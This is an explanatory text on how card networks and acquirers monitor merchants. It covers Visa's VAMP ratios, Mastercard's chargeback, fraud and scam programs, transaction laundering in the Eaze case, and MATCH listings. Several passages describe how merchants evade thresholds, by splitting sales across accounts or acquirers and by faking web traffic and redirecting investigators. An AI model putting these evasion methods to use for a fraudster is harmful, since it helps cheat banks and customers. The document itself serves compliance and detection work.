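Reimage also took payments without a reseller. In 2026 the payment processor Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle FTC charges that included processing more than $30 million for Reimage from 2017 to 2023. The FTC alleged that Nuvei had given Reimage processing accounts through Nuvei's own acquiring bank in Cyprus, so a processor that dealt with Reimage directly had also failed to stop the scheme.

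## Measuring disputes and fraud after approval

Once a merchant is selling, its customers' complaints are usually better evidence about it than its application. Every month Visa and Mastercard calculate each merchant's ratio of number of disputes to number of sales, and penalise the acquirer if it is too high. Visa also counts fraud reports, which issuers must send the network when they believe a payment was fraudulent, whether or not they dispute it.

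### Visa's ratio

Until 2025 Visa had separate programs for fraud and disputes. Pivot Payment's *Impact of Chargebacks* reports that the dispute program's standard limit was 100 disputes a month and a ratio of 0.9 percent. Fines of $50 per dispute began after the fourth month, according to the same source. Visa then merged its programs into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Digital Transactions' *A Year In, VAMP Is Turning Acquirer Anxiety Into Opportunity* (2026) reports that VAMP replaced five programs and 38 procedures for fixing problems.

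Visa calculates one ratio from payments made without the card present, which are mostly online sales:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled sales

All three figures come from the same calendar month, even if the disputes concern earlier sales. Suppose a shop makes 100,000 online Visa sales in a month. Issuers report 900 sales as fraudulent and dispute 700 of those. Customers also dispute 300 other sales, for reasons such as late delivery.

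| | Count |
|---|---|
| Fraud reports | 900 |
| Disputes over the same sales | 700 |
| Other disputes | 300 |
| Total events | 1,900 |
| Ratio (1,900 ÷ 100,000) | 1.9% |

Visa counts 700 of the shop's 1,200 bad sales twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute. According to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, Visa's original plan left out disputes over fraud. That plan would have given this shop a ratio of 1.2 percent. When Visa added those disputes, it raised the limits and cut the fees to compensate.

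A merchant or acquirer has to reach both the ratio and the minimum count to break a limit:

| | Ratio | Minimum events a month |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant, most regions | 1.5% (2.2% before April 2026) | 1,500 |
| Merchant, Central Europe, Middle East and Africa | 2.2% | 150, worth at least $75,000 |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% | Same as for its merchants |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% | Same as for its merchants |

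The example shop would have been within the limit in March 2026 and over it in April. At the $8 per event that Checkout.com lists, the fee for April would be $15,200. The acquirer may pass this fee on to the merchants that raised its ratio, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. A merchant with no breach in the previous 12 months first gets a grace period, which Antom, a payments company, puts at 90 days. A merchant leaves the program after one month below the limit, according to PayPal's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

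A dispute still counts if the merchant wins it or issues an ordinary refund. Stripe's *Monitoring program FAQ* explains that the networks want to measure how well a merchant prevents disputes, and that waiting for outcomes would delay the figures by months. Issuers must report fraud even on a refunded sale, unless the merchant reversed the payment quickly, typically within two hours.

Visa excludes disputes that the merchant resolves through a pre-dispute service, such as Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution, which refunds the customer automatically. It also excludes fraud reports that the merchant answers with what Visa calls Compelling Evidence 3.0, which links the sale to the same customer's earlier purchases. Both exclusions apply only if the case is settled before Visa extracts the data.

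These exclusions can greatly lower a shop's ratio. If the example shop used Rapid Dispute Resolution for 500 of its 1,000 disputes, it would have 1,400 events and a ratio of 1.4 percent, below both limits, even though the same 1,200 sales had gone wrong. Paddle used a similar service to keep its official dispute rate down while it sold Reimage's software.

### The merchants Visa's ratio misses

The minimum count exempts most small sellers. A shop with 2,000 online Visa sales a month and a ratio of 10 percent has only 200 events, and it would need 15,000 sales a month at that ratio to reach the minimum of 1,500. The old dispute program could have applied to it at 100 disputes, so the change left acquirers to deal with more of the small merchants that have the highest ratios.

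A larger merchant can also stay under the minimum by splitting its sales, because Visa groups sales by the name on the card statement, the acquirer and the market. A merchant with 2,700 events on 90,000 sales has a ratio of 3 percent, twice the limit. If it divided those sales equally between two acquirers, each half would have 1,350 events, too few to qualify as excessive.

Since October 2026, Visa's Merchant Elevated Risk Program has assessed individual merchants in Asia Pacific, including new ones with few sales. Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* explains that Visa considers fraud, disputes and declined payments together and doesn't publish its limits. This makes the limits harder to game, but honest merchants can't tell how close they are to exceeding them. According to Checkout.com's *What is the Visa Merchant Elevated Risk Program?*, the acquirer has ten days to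 respond to a finding, and Visa will require it to terminate the merchant unless it can refute the finding. Visa may also let issuers dispute older sales after the usual deadline.

VAMP has a separate measure for card testing, in which criminals submit many card details to a merchant's checkout to see which ones work. Visa's software identifies these attempts, including the ones that issuers decline. A merchant is over the limit if it has at least 300,000 of these attempts in a month and they make up at least 20 percent of its authorization requests. The merchant is usually a victim, so this measures how well it protects its checkout rather than its honesty. Checkout.com lists a fee for exceeding the limit, but Shopify's *Fraud and dispute monitoring programs* and Stripe both say Visa doesn't fine merchants for it.

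### Early results from Visa's program

Visa's chief risk officer, Fabara (2026), reported in *What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security* that nearly half of the acquirers Visa had identified improved within a quarter. The ratio among identified acquirers fell 45 percent from one quarter to the next.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. Visa identifies acquirers when their ratios are unusually high, so some would have improved anyway, and Fabara gives no comparison with similar acquirers outside the program. An acquirer can also lower its ratio by dropping merchants, who may move to another acquirer. Fabara lists "movement away from persistently high-risk traffic" among the causes of the improvement.

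The overall ratio on the issuers' side also fell, by more than 10 percent in a quarter. That drop can't be the result of merchants changing acquirers. But Fabara also credits greater use of pre-dispute tools, which lower the ratio even if the number of problem sales stays the same. Issuers did save more than $30 million in a quarter, which is a real gain because bank staff have to handle each dispute.

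### Mastercard's ratio

Mastercard divides the disputes it receives in one month by the merchant's sales in the month before. It leaves out fraud reports, so it doesn't count the same fraud twice. The choice of month matters most when sales are changing quickly. The table isolates this effect by applying both networks' timing to the same disputes.

| | January sales | February sales | February disputes | Mastercard's timing | Visa's timing |
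|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing shop | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 2% | 1% |
| Shrinking shop | 20,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 1% | 2% |

Customers usually dispute sales from earlier months, so Mastercard's method is probably fairer to a shop whose sales fall after Christmas. It also makes it harder for a fraudster to lower his dispute ratio by growing. If he doubles his sales every month, Visa's method divides his disputes by the current month's sales, whereas Mastercard's divides them by the previous month's, which were half as many.

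Mastercard's Excessive Chargeback Program has two tiers. A merchant enters the lower tier with at least 100 disputes and a dispute ratio of at least 1.5 percent, and the higher tier with at least 300 disputes and a ratio of at least 3 percent. A merchant must meet both conditions to enter the higher tier, so one with 400 disputes and a ratio of 2 percent stays in the lower tier.

A separate Excessive Fraud Merchant program covers online sellers in most countries. A merchant must meet all four of these conditions in a month:

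- at least 1,000 online Mastercard sales
- fraud disputes worth more than $50,000
- a ratio of fraud disputes to the previous month's online sales above 0.5 percent
- little use of 3-D Secure, in which the issuer checks the customer's identity during the purchase (at most 10 percent of payments, or 50 percent in countries that require such checks)

The last condition can exempt a merchant with a lot of fraud. Suppose a US shop has 20,000 online sales in January and 150 fraud disputes of $400 each in February. That is a ratio of 0.75 percent and a total of $60,000, so the shop is in the program if it uses 3-D Secure for 5 percent of its payments, but not if it uses it for 11 percent.

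Under Visa's rules, a US merchant normally isn't liable for fraud on a payment that the issuer authenticated. It loses that protection on domestic payments if reported fraud on its authenticated sales reaches both $75,000 a month and 0.9 percent of those sales' value.

Stripe lists these monthly fines for Mastercard's programs:

| Month over the limit | Excessive chargebacks, lower tier | Excessive chargebacks, higher tier | Excessive fraud |
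|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 4–6 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 7–11 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 12–18 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 19 or more | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

From the fourth month, the chargeback program adds a $5 charge, paid to the issuers, for each dispute above 300. A merchant that exceeds both the fraud and the chargeback limits pays only the fraud fines. To leave a program, a merchant must stay below the limit for three consecutive months.

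A merchant that spent a full year in the higher chargeback tier would owe $383,000 in fines, not counting the $5 charges, but only $3,000 of that would come from the first three months. The fines therefore give a long-term business time to fix its problems but hardly affect a scammer who plans to disappear within a few months.

Mastercard also identifies each merchant by a number that the acquirer assigns, so a business can avoid its dispute threshold too by splitting sales among several accounts. A business with 270 disputes on 9,000 sales has a ratio of 3 percent. If it divides them equally among three accounts, each has 90 disputes, below the threshold of 100. Transact Pro allegedly did much the same for Apex. Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026) recommends comparing the businesses behind different accounts to find such splitting.

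### The Questionable Merchant Audit Program

Mastercard has a separate program for merchants that appear to be taking part in the fraud. Mastercard examines the 120 days before an investigation begins. To qualify, a merchant must have submitted at least $50,000 in at least five transactions and must also meet one of two tests.

The first is that at least half of its volume came from "bust-out" accounts, whose holders typically run up charges they never intend to pay. A merchant can help them by charging their cards for goods that don't exist and sharing the money. The second test requires at least three of these four facts:

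- Fraud made up at least 70 percent of sales.
- Issuers declined or queried at least 20 percent of the authorization requests.
- The merchant had been submitting transactions for less than six months.
- Fraudulent, declined and queried transactions together exceeded the approved ones, by number or value.

An issuer can ask Mastercard to investigate a merchant, and Mastercard may charge the issuer $500 for this. The acquirer has 15 days to contest a preliminary finding. If Mastercard confirms the finding, it names the merchant to its members every month for a year and charges the acquirer for part of the issuers' fraud losses. An acquirer that keeps the merchant must also accept valid disputes over the merchant's fraudulent sales for at least another year.

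These tests have such high thresholds that an honest merchant would rarely meet them, but they also miss most scams. A fake shop that delivers nothing might have a fraud rate well below 70 percent in Mastercard's records, because many customers wait weeks before complaining and some never complain. The program is most useful for compensating issuers after an obvious fraud.

### Mastercard's 2026 standards on scams

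On 24 July 2026 Mastercard introduced rules aimed at merchants that trick customers into paying. A customer who buys a sofa from a fake shop has authorised the payment, so checks for stolen cards don't catch the fraud. Musante (2026), in *Mastercard's Scam Merchant Monitoring Program (SMMP)*, describes the rules as a significant departure from fraud models that focus on unauthorised payments.

Under the new rules, four kinds of evidence trigger an investigation. The details come from Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* and Yaremchuk (2026), in *Mastercard's revised scam merchant monitoring*:

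1. **Declines.** The share of payments that issuers approve drops by half, or below 30 percent, within 72 hours in which the merchant makes about 25 or more attempted sales. Card-testing attacks and technical failures at the acquirer don't count.
2. **A letter from Mastercard** linking the merchant to a suspected scam.
3. **An alert from a monitoring company** that the merchant may be running a scam or doing something illegal.
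4. **Early complaints about a new merchant**, meaning one with less than about six months of Mastercard sales.

A new merchant meets the fourth trigger if two issuers each report at least one payment as a scam, if two issuers file disputes whose documents mention a scam or manipulation, or if refunds and disputes together exceed 5 percent of sales over 30 days. The last condition applies only if the merchant makes at least about 500 sales.

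The two guides differ on the first trigger. Checkout.com describes a drop of at least 50 percent in a merchant's approval rate, and Yaremchuk a drop of 50 percentage points. A fall from 90 to 44 percent would meet Checkout.com's version but not Yaremchuk's. On Tap's *Mastercard's new scam rules* names GLB 12772 as the governing document, which an acquirer should follow if the guides conflict.

Hyman describes a 72-hour deadline for starting the investigation, but Checkout.com says the acquirer must also reach a preliminary decision by then. The acquirer normally reviews the merchant's website and recent sales and asks the merchant for an explanation. If it confirms a scam, it must immediately block the merchant's Mastercard and Maestro payments and list the merchant on MATCH. If it clears the merchant, it must keep a record of its reasons.

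Chargeflow notes that a merchant with an acceptable dispute ratio can still trigger these rules, and that a confirmed scam leads to termination without a fine or grace period. Cartis Payments describes compulsory website scans that take place before a new merchant's first sale.

### Speed against false alarms

Honest merchants will trigger some of these investigations. McGirr (2026), a disputes consultant, lists fast growth, late deliveries, refunds and recurring billing among the innocent causes of the same patterns. A shorter investigation gives a merchant less time to explain these patterns.

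Subscription sellers are especially at risk of failing the 5 percent test. Suppose a new app makes 2,000 Mastercard sales in 30 days. It refunds 90 customers who forgot to cancel, and another 15 dispute the charge. The 105 refunds and disputes equal 5.25 percent of sales, so the acquirer has to investigate, even though disputes alone are only 0.75 percent.

The app could avoid the investigation by refusing refunds, which would be worse for its customers. If it refused all 90 and half of those customers disputed the charge, it would have 60 disputes and no refunds, for a combined rate of 3 percent. It would also stay out of the Excessive Chargeback Program, which requires 100 disputes. A rule that counts refunds the same as disputes gives a new seller some reason to refuse refunds, at least until its acquirer notices the disputes.

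The argument for speed is that the older programs act too late to stop a scam. The fraudulent furniture shop in the earlier example took $1,000 a day, so each month of delay cost its customers about $30,000. Mastercard's first fine under the chargeback program would be $1,000 and would come in the second month over the limit. Hyman adds that scams also hurt honest merchants, because wary shoppers abandon more purchases.

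The 72-hour rule shortens only the acquirer's delay. The furniture shop's customers had no reason to complain before day 59, so until then only a suspicious issuer, a website scan or a monitoring company could have flagged it. The shop might also make too few sales for the 5 percent test to apply, although scam reports from two issuers would be enough at any volume.

The triggers seem to be reasonable grounds for investigating a merchant but poor grounds for closing its account. The rules separate the two steps, but acquirers may treat a trigger as reason enough to close an account. If a new merchant sells $20,000 a month and the acquirer keeps 1 percent, the acquirer earns $200 a month, which might not cover a few hours of an analyst's time. Dropping the merchant may therefore be cheaper than investigating, even if the alarm is false. Mastercard's announcement includes no estimate of how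 many flagged merchants will be honest, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Payments Dive notes that Visa's program leaves more of the decision to the acquirer and uses fees as the incentive. This is easier on a merchant with a good explanation, but Visa's 1,500-event minimum would also let most new scams through.

### Why acquirers act below the published limits

A merchant can lose its account with a ratio well below 1.5 percent. One reason is that Visa holds the acquirer's whole portfolio to a stricter limit than any single merchant. Suppose an acquirer has 1,000,000 online sales a month and 4,500 events, a ratio of 0.45 percent. It then adds a merchant with 100,000 sales and 1,400 events:

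(4,500 + 1,400) ÷ (1,000,000 + 100,000) = 0.54%

The new merchant is within its own limit at 1.4 percent, but it has pushed the acquirer over 0.5 percent. Checkout.com lists a fee of $4 per event for exceeding that level. If the fee applied to every event in the portfolio, the total would be $23,600 a month. If the merchant's average sale is $20 and the acquirer keeps 1 percent, the acquirer earns $20,000 from the merchant, which is less than the fees, so it would do better to refuse the merchant.

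Visa also charges fees for other merchants when their acquirer's overall ratio is high. Once that ratio reaches 0.7 percent, the fee is $8 per event for each of the acquirer's merchants with a ratio of at least 0.5 percent. A shop with 60 events on 10,000 sales a month would then incur $480 in monthly fees, but none at an acquirer with a low enough ratio. Stripe describes merchants with at least five events and a ratio of 0.5 percent as "non-compliant" and says Visa may charge fees for them. The small seller with a 10 percent ratio could therefore still incur fees.

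Mastercard requires acquirers to set their own limits for fraud, disputes and declined payments, low enough to keep merchants out of its programs. It also recommends watching any merchant whose fraud rate exceeds the acquirer's average by 150 percent or more. If the average is 0.1 percent, that means any merchant at 0.25 percent or higher. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* advised merchants to set an internal alert at 1.5 percent when Visa's limit was 2.2 percent.

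Acquirers also know that the dispute ratio lags behind sales. A merchant whose ratio reaches 1 percent this month may already have made the sales that customers will dispute over the next four months, so the acquirer has reason to hold back payouts now.

A merchant can ask its acquirer for its fraud and dispute figures, which Mastercard's rules require the acquirer to provide at least monthly. The merchant should also ask what limit the acquirer uses, because it is more likely to lose its account for exceeding that limit than any other.

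## Finding merchants that process sales for someone else

A merchant with correct paperwork and few disputes may still be submitting another business's sales as its own. The hidden business usually can't get an account itself, perhaps because its product is illegal or because an earlier processor put it on MATCH.

A merchant that processes card sales for someone else is engaged in transaction laundering, which Mastercard defines as submitting card sales "not pursuant to a Merchant Agreement in effect between the Acquirer and Merchant". The definition covers a lamp shop that lets a friend take card payments for pottery through its account, because it doesn't require illegal goods or an intent to deceive.

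The older US rule, 16 CFR 310.3(c), calls the practice credit card laundering. It forbids a merchant from submitting a telemarketing sale that didn't take place between the cardholder and that merchant, and forbids anyone else from getting a merchant to do so. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes an exception for whatever the card system expressly permits, which allows for payment facilitators. The rule covers only telemarketing, so prosecutors need other laws, such as the bank fraud statute, for purely online sales.

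### Why approval doesn't catch it

Suppose Ana's lamp shop sells $50,000 of lamps a month and agrees to process another $10,000 for a website that sells unlicensed sleeping pills:

1. A customer enters her card details on the pill website.
2. The website's checkout sends them to the processor under the lamp shop's identification number.
3. The issuer sees the lamp shop's name, location and category code, and approves the sale.
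4. The acquirer pays the lamp shop, which keeps a share and passes on the rest.

Everything in the acquirer's file on the shop is still true. Ana is who she says she is, she is authorized to act for the company, and an inspector would find a room full of lamps. Repeating the checks would only confirm this, because the acquirer doesn't know about the pill seller. The acquirer might mistake the extra $10,000 for the shop's own sales in a good month.

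A launderer can also set up a front, a company that exists only to hold the merchant account, often with a nominee as its owner. Fronts are probably easier to catch than genuine shops that rent out their accounts, because a front has no real customers, stock or deliveries.

### The Eaze case

Eaze delivers marijuana from dispensaries in US states that allow it, and Hamid Akhavan and Ruben Weigand helped it take card payments. Marijuana was illegal under federal law throughout the scheme, and Visa and Mastercard prohibited its sale in the US. Eaze's former chief executive, James Patterson, testified that no US bank would open merchant accounts for cannabis businesses and that customers could at first pay only in cash.

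*Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million* (2021), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the trial evidence on a scheme that processed marijuana sales through fake online shops. Two men and their partners used shell companies to open accounts for more than a dozen of these shops at acquiring banks outside the US. The shops had names such as Diver Kingdom and Happy Puppy Box and claimed to sell diving gear, dog products, face cream or green tea. The marijuana sales carried category codes for other types of business, including cosmetics shops, freight carriers, stenographers and piano shops.

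The group prepared for the checks it expected:

- **Applications.** Akhavan asked an associate to look for mistakes before the applications went to the banks. He wanted to "give them absolutely no reason to look due to anything not matching", according to a comment of his that a witness read out at the trial.
- **Website reviews.** The group generated fake visits so that the shops would seem to have customers.
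- **Confused customers.** A customer who saw a dog-products shop on her card statement might call her bank and mention marijuana. If she typed in the shop's web address instead, tracking software recognised that she had visited Eaze's site and sent her to a page connected to Eaze. A bank investigator at the same address saw only the fake shop.
- **Bank staff.** Oliver Hargreaves, who took part in the scheme and later cooperated with prosecutors, testified that he understood Akhavan and Weigand to be working with insiders at the acquiring banks. He thought almost everyone else at those banks believed the business was legal.

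At first, all the sales appeared under one shop's name. Later the group used 12 or 15 names at once, according to Patterson.

In about April 2019, a Mastercard employee noticed something odd and reported a merchant that was selling marijuana through a mobile app. The scheme had been running for years before Mastercard learned of it. Mastercard contacted the acquirer, which confirmed the sales and closed the accounts.

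In March 2021 a jury convicted both men of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Akhavan got 30 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and Weigand got 15 months and a $50,000 fine. The federal sentencing guidelines called for life in prison for Akhavan, according to MMJDaily's *Ex-Eaze consultants sentenced to prison for cannabis payment scheme*, and Judge Jed Rakoff sharply criticised the guidelines.

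The scheme processed about $156.2 million, and Akhavan charged about $17.2 million, or 11 percent, for his services. Transact Pro took a similar share, 12 percent, of Apex's dollar sales.

### The defence that nobody lost money

In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Akhavan and Weigand (2023) told the Supreme Court that Eaze's customers had received what they ordered at the agreed price and paid with their own money, and that the banks had earned their usual fees.

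At trial the two men also argued that the false details hadn't mattered to the issuers. An issuer approves a sale in under a second and never learns what the product is. Their best evidence was that US banks went on approving tens of millions of dollars of Eaze purchases after the indictment. Customers were now paying by buying USD Coin, a cryptocurrency, through a company called Circle.

Rakoff allowed the jury to hear this argument but found it strained. He wrote that the banks might not have noticed the Circle purchases, and that Bank of America reported them to the networks when it found out. He also asked why the defendants had gone to such lengths to hide the marijuana if they thought the banks didn't care.

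The federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions in *United States v. Weigand (Akhavan)* (2022) despite the lack of a loss. It held that the relevant part of the bank fraud statute requires intent to obtain a bank's property through false statements, but not intent to harm the bank.

Judge Rakoff first ordered Akhavan to forfeit $17.2 million, then cut this to $103,750, the value of the Eaze stock Akhavan had received, partly because "no one lost money". The appeals court told Rakoff to reconsider and suggested that getting banks to process sales they would otherwise have refused was itself a harm. *After Loss in Eaze Bank Fraud Trial Akhavan Hit With $17M Forfeiture* (Lee, 2024) reports that Akhavan again had to forfeit the larger sum.

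The claim that nobody lost money seems right for the issuers, but the acquirers took a considerable risk. Under Mastercard's 2025 rules, twelve fronts selling something illegal could bring penalties of $200,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. The scheme lasted partly because Eaze's customers got what they wanted and had little reason to dispute the sales, so monitoring based on disputes would have found little.

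### Many accounts for one telemarketer

Laundering works differently when the merchant's customers are unhappy. In 2017 the FTC sued several sales agents and Electronic Payment Systems, a Colorado company that signed up merchants for an acquirer. The FTC alleged that the defendants had opened dozens of accounts in the names of fictitious companies for one client, Money Now Funding. Money Now Funding was a telemarketer that sold worthless business opportunities.

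Like Apex, Money Now Funding needed many accounts because a single one would soon have had too many disputes. Electronic Payment Systems was better placed to see the pattern because it received all the applications. It settled in 2022 and accepted restrictions on its future business.

Neither case shows how common laundering is. Courts see only the schemes that someone noticed, and a successful one looks like ordinary sales. Estimates from companies that sell detection software deserve particular caution, because those companies benefit if the problem seems large.

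### Mastercard's warning signs

Mastercard requires all acquirers to review their merchants periodically for laundering. It recommends specific checks only to acquirers in most of Europe, and suggests that they pause a merchant's payouts if a check raises an alert. The table lists the main checks. Its last two columns are interpretations, some of which draw on the Eaze case.

| Warning sign | What it can miss | Possible innocent explanation |
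|---|---|---|
| Products that don't fit the business or its category code | A front whose website shows the right products, like Eaze's diving shop | The shop has widened its range |
| Customer service that nobody answers, or contact details without the merchant's name | A front with a working phone line | The owner works alone and uses a free email address |
| Very low approval rate | Willing customers with valid cards | Many customers' saved cards have expired |
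| Many sales from unexpected countries | A front that claims to sell to the hidden seller's market | A product has become popular abroad |
| Missing or wrong card security codes | A hidden website that asks for the code | The merchant bills subscriptions, and can't store the code |
| Unrealistic offers and countdown timers | Anything sold at a normal price | Aggressive but honest marketing |
| Many web addresses under one merchant | A separate account for each address | One website per country or brand |

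Most of these signs work better for finding scams and stolen cards than for finding a seller like Eaze. A low approval rate, for example, suggests that issuers distrust the payments, but Eaze's customers used their own cards.

Mastercard's *Stopping scam sites* (2025) recommends limiting each merchant that signs up through a facilitator to, ideally, three active web addresses. This makes it harder to hide a website selling pills among 50 selling lamps, but it doesn't stop a merchant from processing sales for a website it never declared.

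A genuine shop that rents out its account also avoids Mastercard's 2026 triggers for new merchants. The triggers don't apply to a lamp shop that has traded for five years, even if the pill seller using its account has only just started.

Comparing merchants can help find hidden sellers, as it can with nominees. If the same few thousand people buy from a diving shop, a dog-products shop and a face-cream shop in turn, the three may have the same hidden seller. Mastercard requires a version of this check for merchants that charge customers who fail to cancel. The acquirer must look for the same card number at two or more such merchants within 60 days, and take reasonable steps to verify that the sales are genuine. Many matches will be innocent, because plenty of people have two subscriptions. The check also misses a seller that uses a different acquirer for each front.

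Issuers can also look for these merchants. A Bank of America executive testified in the Eaze trial that a team searched each month's transactions for words such as "cannabis", looked up the merchants it found, and referred suspicious ones to Visa or Mastercard. The networks cut off some of them, but others turned out to have nothing to do with marijuana. A search like this would miss a merchant whose name contains no such word, such as Happy Puppy Box. Category codes don't help much either, even when they are correct. Mastercard had legal cannabis shops in Canada use the code for pharmacies, so a US issuer couldn't use the code to tell marijuana sales from pharmacy sales.

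### Web crawling and test purchases

A web crawler is a program that visits a merchant's website repeatedly and compares its pages with what the acquirer approved. It can spot new products, and some crawlers can find near-identical websites that may belong to one seller. False alarms are common when searching for near-identical websites because many honest shops use the same template.

Mastercard's guide also recommends tools that track web traffic. A shop with $1 million in monthly online sales and hardly any website visitors needs an explanation, though it may have an honest one, such as most customers ordering through an app. The Eaze group's fake visits would have made comparing sales with traffic less useful.

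The main weakness of crawling is that it starts from the addresses the acquirer knows. A crawler at Ana's shop would find only lamps, and one at Diver Kingdom would have found diving gear. A crawler would probably have missed the Eaze group's redirection too, because it normally has no record of earlier visits to other websites. An investigator who had browsed Eaze first might have seen it.

An investigator can instead start from the hidden seller, by buying something from the suspicious website and checking which merchant's name appears on the card statement. One purchase from Eaze would have revealed one of the fake shops. If Eaze had used 15 names and picked one at random for each sale, seeing them all would have taken about 50 purchases on average.

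With an issuer's help, an investigator can identify the merchant without completing the purchase. She uses a card that the issuer will decline, which works because the authorization request already contains the merchant's name. This avoids paying for illegal goods. It doesn't help if the seller deals only with customers it knows, or if nobody suspects the website.

Investigators can also order a product from the approved shop and see whether it arrives. This works well for detecting a front with nothing to sell, although an honest shop may also fail to deliver because it is out of stock. It wouldn't detect Ana, because she would send the lamp.

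An unfamiliar name on a card statement does not by itself show that a merchant is processing sales for someone else, because the name may belong to the shop's parent company or to a lawful merchant of record. The investigator therefore has to ask the acquirer which websites it approved for that account. Mastercard requires acquirers to keep a list of these websites, so an honest merchant that opens a second one should have it added before taking payments there.

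## Closing an account and listing the merchant on MATCH

When monitoring reveals a scam, laundering or too many disputes, the processor may close the merchant's account. Card sales then stop, and the processor may hold the merchant's money for months. If the acquirer also lists the merchant on MATCH, Mastercard's database of terminated merchants, the business and its owners may struggle to get another account for five years.

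### How a termination unfolds

A processor will probably contact a merchant about a rising dispute ratio before closing its account, but a suspected scammer's payments may stop without warning because Mastercard requires the acquirer to block a confirmed scam immediately.

Processors' contracts allow them to close an account without warning. Stripe's contract, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lets it close an account at any time and requires it to notify the merchant only "in accordance with Law". The legal notice period varies by country. In the EU, a processor must by default give at least two months' notice to end an open-ended contract, but it can agree with most business customers to waive this requirement.

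Stripe can suspend a merchant immediately if it reasonably believes that serving the merchant would break the law or the terms of a bank or card network, ConductAtlas reports. It can also do so if the merchant becomes insolvent or breaches its contract. PayPal also reserves the right to suspend or terminate merchants. Adyen could normally end a merchant's contract if the merchant didn't increase its deposit on time.

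Suppose a processor decides on 1 March to close the lamp shop's account. It pauses payouts that day but lets the shop keep selling for another 30 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The processor decides to close the account and pauses payouts |
| 6 March | Deadline for listing the shop on MATCH, if one of the listing reasons applies |
| 31 March | The shop makes its last card sale |
| 29 June | A 120-day payout pause ends (typical at Stripe) |
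| 28 August | A 180-day hold ends (the longest that PayPal's clause allows) |
| March, five years later | Mastercard deletes the MATCH record |

The deadline for listing a shop on MATCH runs from the decision to close its account, not from the day the account closes. Another processor could therefore find the shop on MATCH while the shop is still selling through its old account. The shop also has to look for a new processor while it can't use its own money, so it may be unable to pay an upfront reserve.

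The old processor uses the held money to cover disputes. If it holds $20,000 of the shop's money and customers later dispute $7,000 of sales, $13,000 should be left, minus any fees. If they dispute $25,000, the processor is $5,000 short. Stripe, for example, can take the shortfall from the merchant's reserve, bank account or backup payment method, and in some cases from the Stripe accounts of related companies.

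The merchant may go bankrupt before the disputes arrive. Stripe therefore takes a security interest in the merchant's sales money and reserve, which should put it ahead of ordinary suppliers when creditors divide what is left. In the European Economic Area, Stripe's terms make Stripe the owner of the reserve.

A merchant can't always avoid a hold by closing its account first. PayPal doesn't let a customer close a Balance Account, which goes with a personal account, to evade an investigation or while the account has an open dispute, a negative balance or a hold.

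Stripe's terms forbid users to create an account for the benefit of anyone Stripe has suspended or terminated, unless Stripe agrees. A friend who opens one for the merchant without that agreement could lose the new account too.

### When the acquirer must list a merchant

MATCH stands for Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants. It is decades old, and many people in the industry still use an earlier name, the terminated merchant file. The rules below come from chapter 11 of Mastercard's February 2025 security manual. Woodward's *How to get off the MATCH list* cites a newer edition, dated 3 February 2026, so a merchant contesting a listing should ask its acquirer for the current text.

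When either side acts to end the relationship, Mastercard requires the acquirer to list the merchant on MATCH if the acquirer has reason to believe that one of the listing reasons applies. The acquirer must do this within five calendar days of its decision or the merchant's notice, whichever comes first. The five days also start when the acquirer learns of a problem that meets one of the listing reasons.

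A merchant therefore can't escape a listing by closing its account itself. If a shop with too many disputes switches to a cheaper processor, its old acquirer has to list it. The shop would do better to reduce its disputes before giving notice.

Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* says acquirers must list a merchant that meets the MATCH criteria, even if it does so months after its account closed. A closed shop is at risk because customers can still dispute old sales, and it has no new sales to keep its dispute ratio down. Stripe also says the acquirer has only one business day to list the merchant.

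The acquirer needs only a reason to believe that a ground for listing applies, not proof, and the manual doesn't require it to hear the merchant's side first. An acquirer that fails to list a merchant risks a penalty. If another acquirer later takes the merchant on and loses money, it can also file a compliance case against the first acquirer, which may lose. A compliance case is a claim between banks over a broken network rule. An acquirer that submits wrong data risks a penalty only if it doesn't correct the data within a reasonable time. When in doubt, an acquirer is therefore safer listing the merchant.

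### The reason codes

The 2025 manual has 11 reason codes. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Code | Reason | How an honest merchant might end up with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account data compromise | Hackers stole card details from its website and used them |
| 3 | Transaction laundering | It took payments for a friend without knowing the rule |
| 4 | Excessive chargebacks | A supplier failed and orders arrived late |
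| 5 | Excessive fraud | Criminals bought its goods with stolen cards |
| 6 | Coercion (a sale made under threat of harm or theft) | Hardly possible without a mistake |
| 8 | Questionable Merchant Audit Program | Very unlikely, given the programme's high thresholds |
| 9 | Liquidation or insolvency | It ran out of money |
| 10 | Violation of Mastercard's standards | It broke a rule on minimum purchases or card surcharges |
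| 12 | Breach of the card industry's data security standard | It didn't maintain the required security |
| 13 | Illegal transactions | It misjudged the law in a customer's country |
| 14 | Identity theft | Someone else used its name to open the account |

Most of these codes can apply to a merchant that never meant to cheat anyone. Code 10 gives the acquirer the most room for judgment because it covers so many rules, including the accuracy of the business name and category code on each payment.

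None of the codes is specifically for scams, although Checkout.com says Mastercard's 2026 rules require acquirers to list merchants they confirm as scams. An acquirer using the 2025 codes would probably choose code 13, or code 4 or 5 if the merchant's chargeback or fraud numbers were high enough.

### The numbers for disputes and fraud

Code 4 applies if a merchant's disputes over the previous three months exceed 1.5 percent of its Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 Mastercard sales in three months and customers dispute 60 of them, at $100 each:

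60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

60 × $100 = $6,000

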